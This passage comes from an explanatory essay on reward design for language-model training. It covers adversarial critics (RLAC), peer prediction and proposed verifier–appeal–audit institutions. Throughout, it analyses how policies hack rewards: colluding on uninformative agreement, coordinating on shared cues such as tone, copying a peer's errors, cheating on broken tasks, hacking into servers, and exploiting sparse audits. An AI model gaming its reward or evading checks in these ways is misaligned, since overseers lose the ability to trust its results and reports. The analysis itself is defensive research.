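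Another comparison uses the validator to check every fact, without a critic. With Qwen3-4B, this approach averaged 79.3% accuracy over three runs, while RLAC averaged 83.1% with less than a fifth of the validator calls. The critic therefore greatly reduces checking and may slightly improve accuracy. However, the same fact-checking method produced the reward and the test scores, so errors in it could inflate both.

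For code, the critic proposes a test input, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over nine benchmark scores from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on existing tests used eleven times as many problems and raised the average to 55.9. Freezing the critic lowered the score on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, from 93.3% to 92.1%, a difference of two problems.

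Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct itself wrote the reference solutions for code, which were then filtered with the existing tests. If the generator and the reference misread a problem in the same way, their outputs match and the critic loses even when it has found a real bug. Wu and colleagues repeated the run with reference solutions by GPT-4o and got an average of 56.5. Errors specific to the Qwen model therefore seem to have had little effect, although this doesn't rule out errors that both models share.

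### Paying respondents to predict each other

RLAC needs a validator that can settle disputes. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduces *peer prediction*, a method for cases in which nobody will ever check the truth, such as customer reviews. The method pays each respondent according to how well her report predicts another respondent's report.

Suppose two people each try a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private impression that matches the truth 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the first has a good impression, the chance that the second has one too is

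$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

After a bad impression, the chance is 0.32. The mechanism knows these figures. It treats the report "good" as a 68% forecast that the other person will report "good", and the report "bad" as a 32% forecast. It then applies the negative Brier score used earlier for forecasts of real events. For someone with a good impression, the average payments are:

| Her report | Other respondent is honest | Other respondent always says "good" |
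|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| "Bad" | −0.35 | −0.46 |

If the other respondent is honest, a respondent earns the most by reporting honestly, whether her impression was good or bad. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by changing her report alone.

But the last column contains another equilibrium, in which both respondents always say "good". Each loses only 0.10, and neither gains by switching. They do better than two honest respondents, even though their reports contain no information. Reinforcement learning moves policies towards higher reward, so two policies trained against each other could easily end up in this equilibrium.

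One fix is to compare respondents across several products, rewarding them for agreeing about the same product and subtracting how often they agree on different products. Two honest respondents receive $0.68 - 0.50 = 0.18$ on average, and two who always say "good" receive $1 - 1 = 0$.

The repair doesn't help if the respondents share a cue unrelated to the truth. Imagine two language models grading answers, half of which are written in a confident tone. Each model identifies the tone correctly 95% of the time but judges correctness accurately only 80% of the time. If both report the tone as though it were their verdict, they agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the answers and receive a reward of $0.905 - 0.50 = 0.405$, more than twice the reward for honesty. The mechanism rewards whatever the respondents can most reliably coordinate on, and models trained on much the same text share many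 such cues. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong option is a reason to worry about this.

A policy can also learn wrong answers from independent respondents if it can predict their answers well. As with a blind solver, the policy gets the most reward by reproducing a frozen peer's mistakes. If the peer is a copy of the policy, the reward is close to the agreement reward discussed earlier.

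Giving the respondents different evidence would help. If one model reads a company's accounts and another reads its customers' complaints, they share fewer cues to agree on besides the state of the company. The developer could also ask each model the question without its document, and reward only agreement beyond what those answers would produce. This would remove much of the reward for shared prejudices, though not for misleading features that both documents contain.

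### Designing institutions around the reward

Some researchers propose going beyond a single opponent to something closer to a legal system. They argue that a policy that hacks its reward is doing what it was trained to do, and that people who patch each exploit by hand will fall behind as optimisation grows stronger, so the defence should use optimisation too. In such a system, a verifier trains against the policy and keeps an archive of past exploits. The policy can appeal against a broken task or a faulty verdict, and after each episode it reports its own shortcuts for a separate reward. A stronger verifier, overseen by people, settles disagreements and audits some episodes at random.

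An opponent can't solve the problem of a task that requires a file the developer forgot to supply, where the policy can earn a reward only by cheating. The policy could instead appeal by submitting evidence that the file is missing, along with its estimated chance that the appeal will succeed, and receive a Brier score for that estimate. If only 20% of its appeals succeed, claiming 90% every time gives it an average loss of 0.65, compared with 0.16 for an honest 20%. Since a policy could avoid this loss by never appealing, the developer also has to ask for the estimate at random moments.

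The strongest objection is that every verifier in this system is another model, and none can supply a fact about the developer's wishes that nobody has recorded. The policy can collect any number of rewards from the verifier, but the verifier has only a limited number of human decisions to learn from. If the policy and all the verifiers share a blind spot, they agree and no dispute arises. Only the people who audit the top verifier can correct it.

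Supporters of the idea largely accept this limit, but they reply that many current exploits are not subtle. Any judge that looked would label breaking into another company's servers as wrong, but nothing passes this judgment on to the reward. Better institutions could fix that kind of failure without new information about what people want.

Random audits are the part of the system that can bring in new information, but rare audits deter a policy only weakly. Consider a task that the policy can't solve honestly, where a successful hack gets a reward of 1 and an honest failure gets 0. If the developer audits 1% of episodes and every audit catches the hack, the penalty must exceed 99 for hacking to have a lower expected reward than failing honestly. With a smaller penalty, the developer can still learn from the audits which exploit to close.
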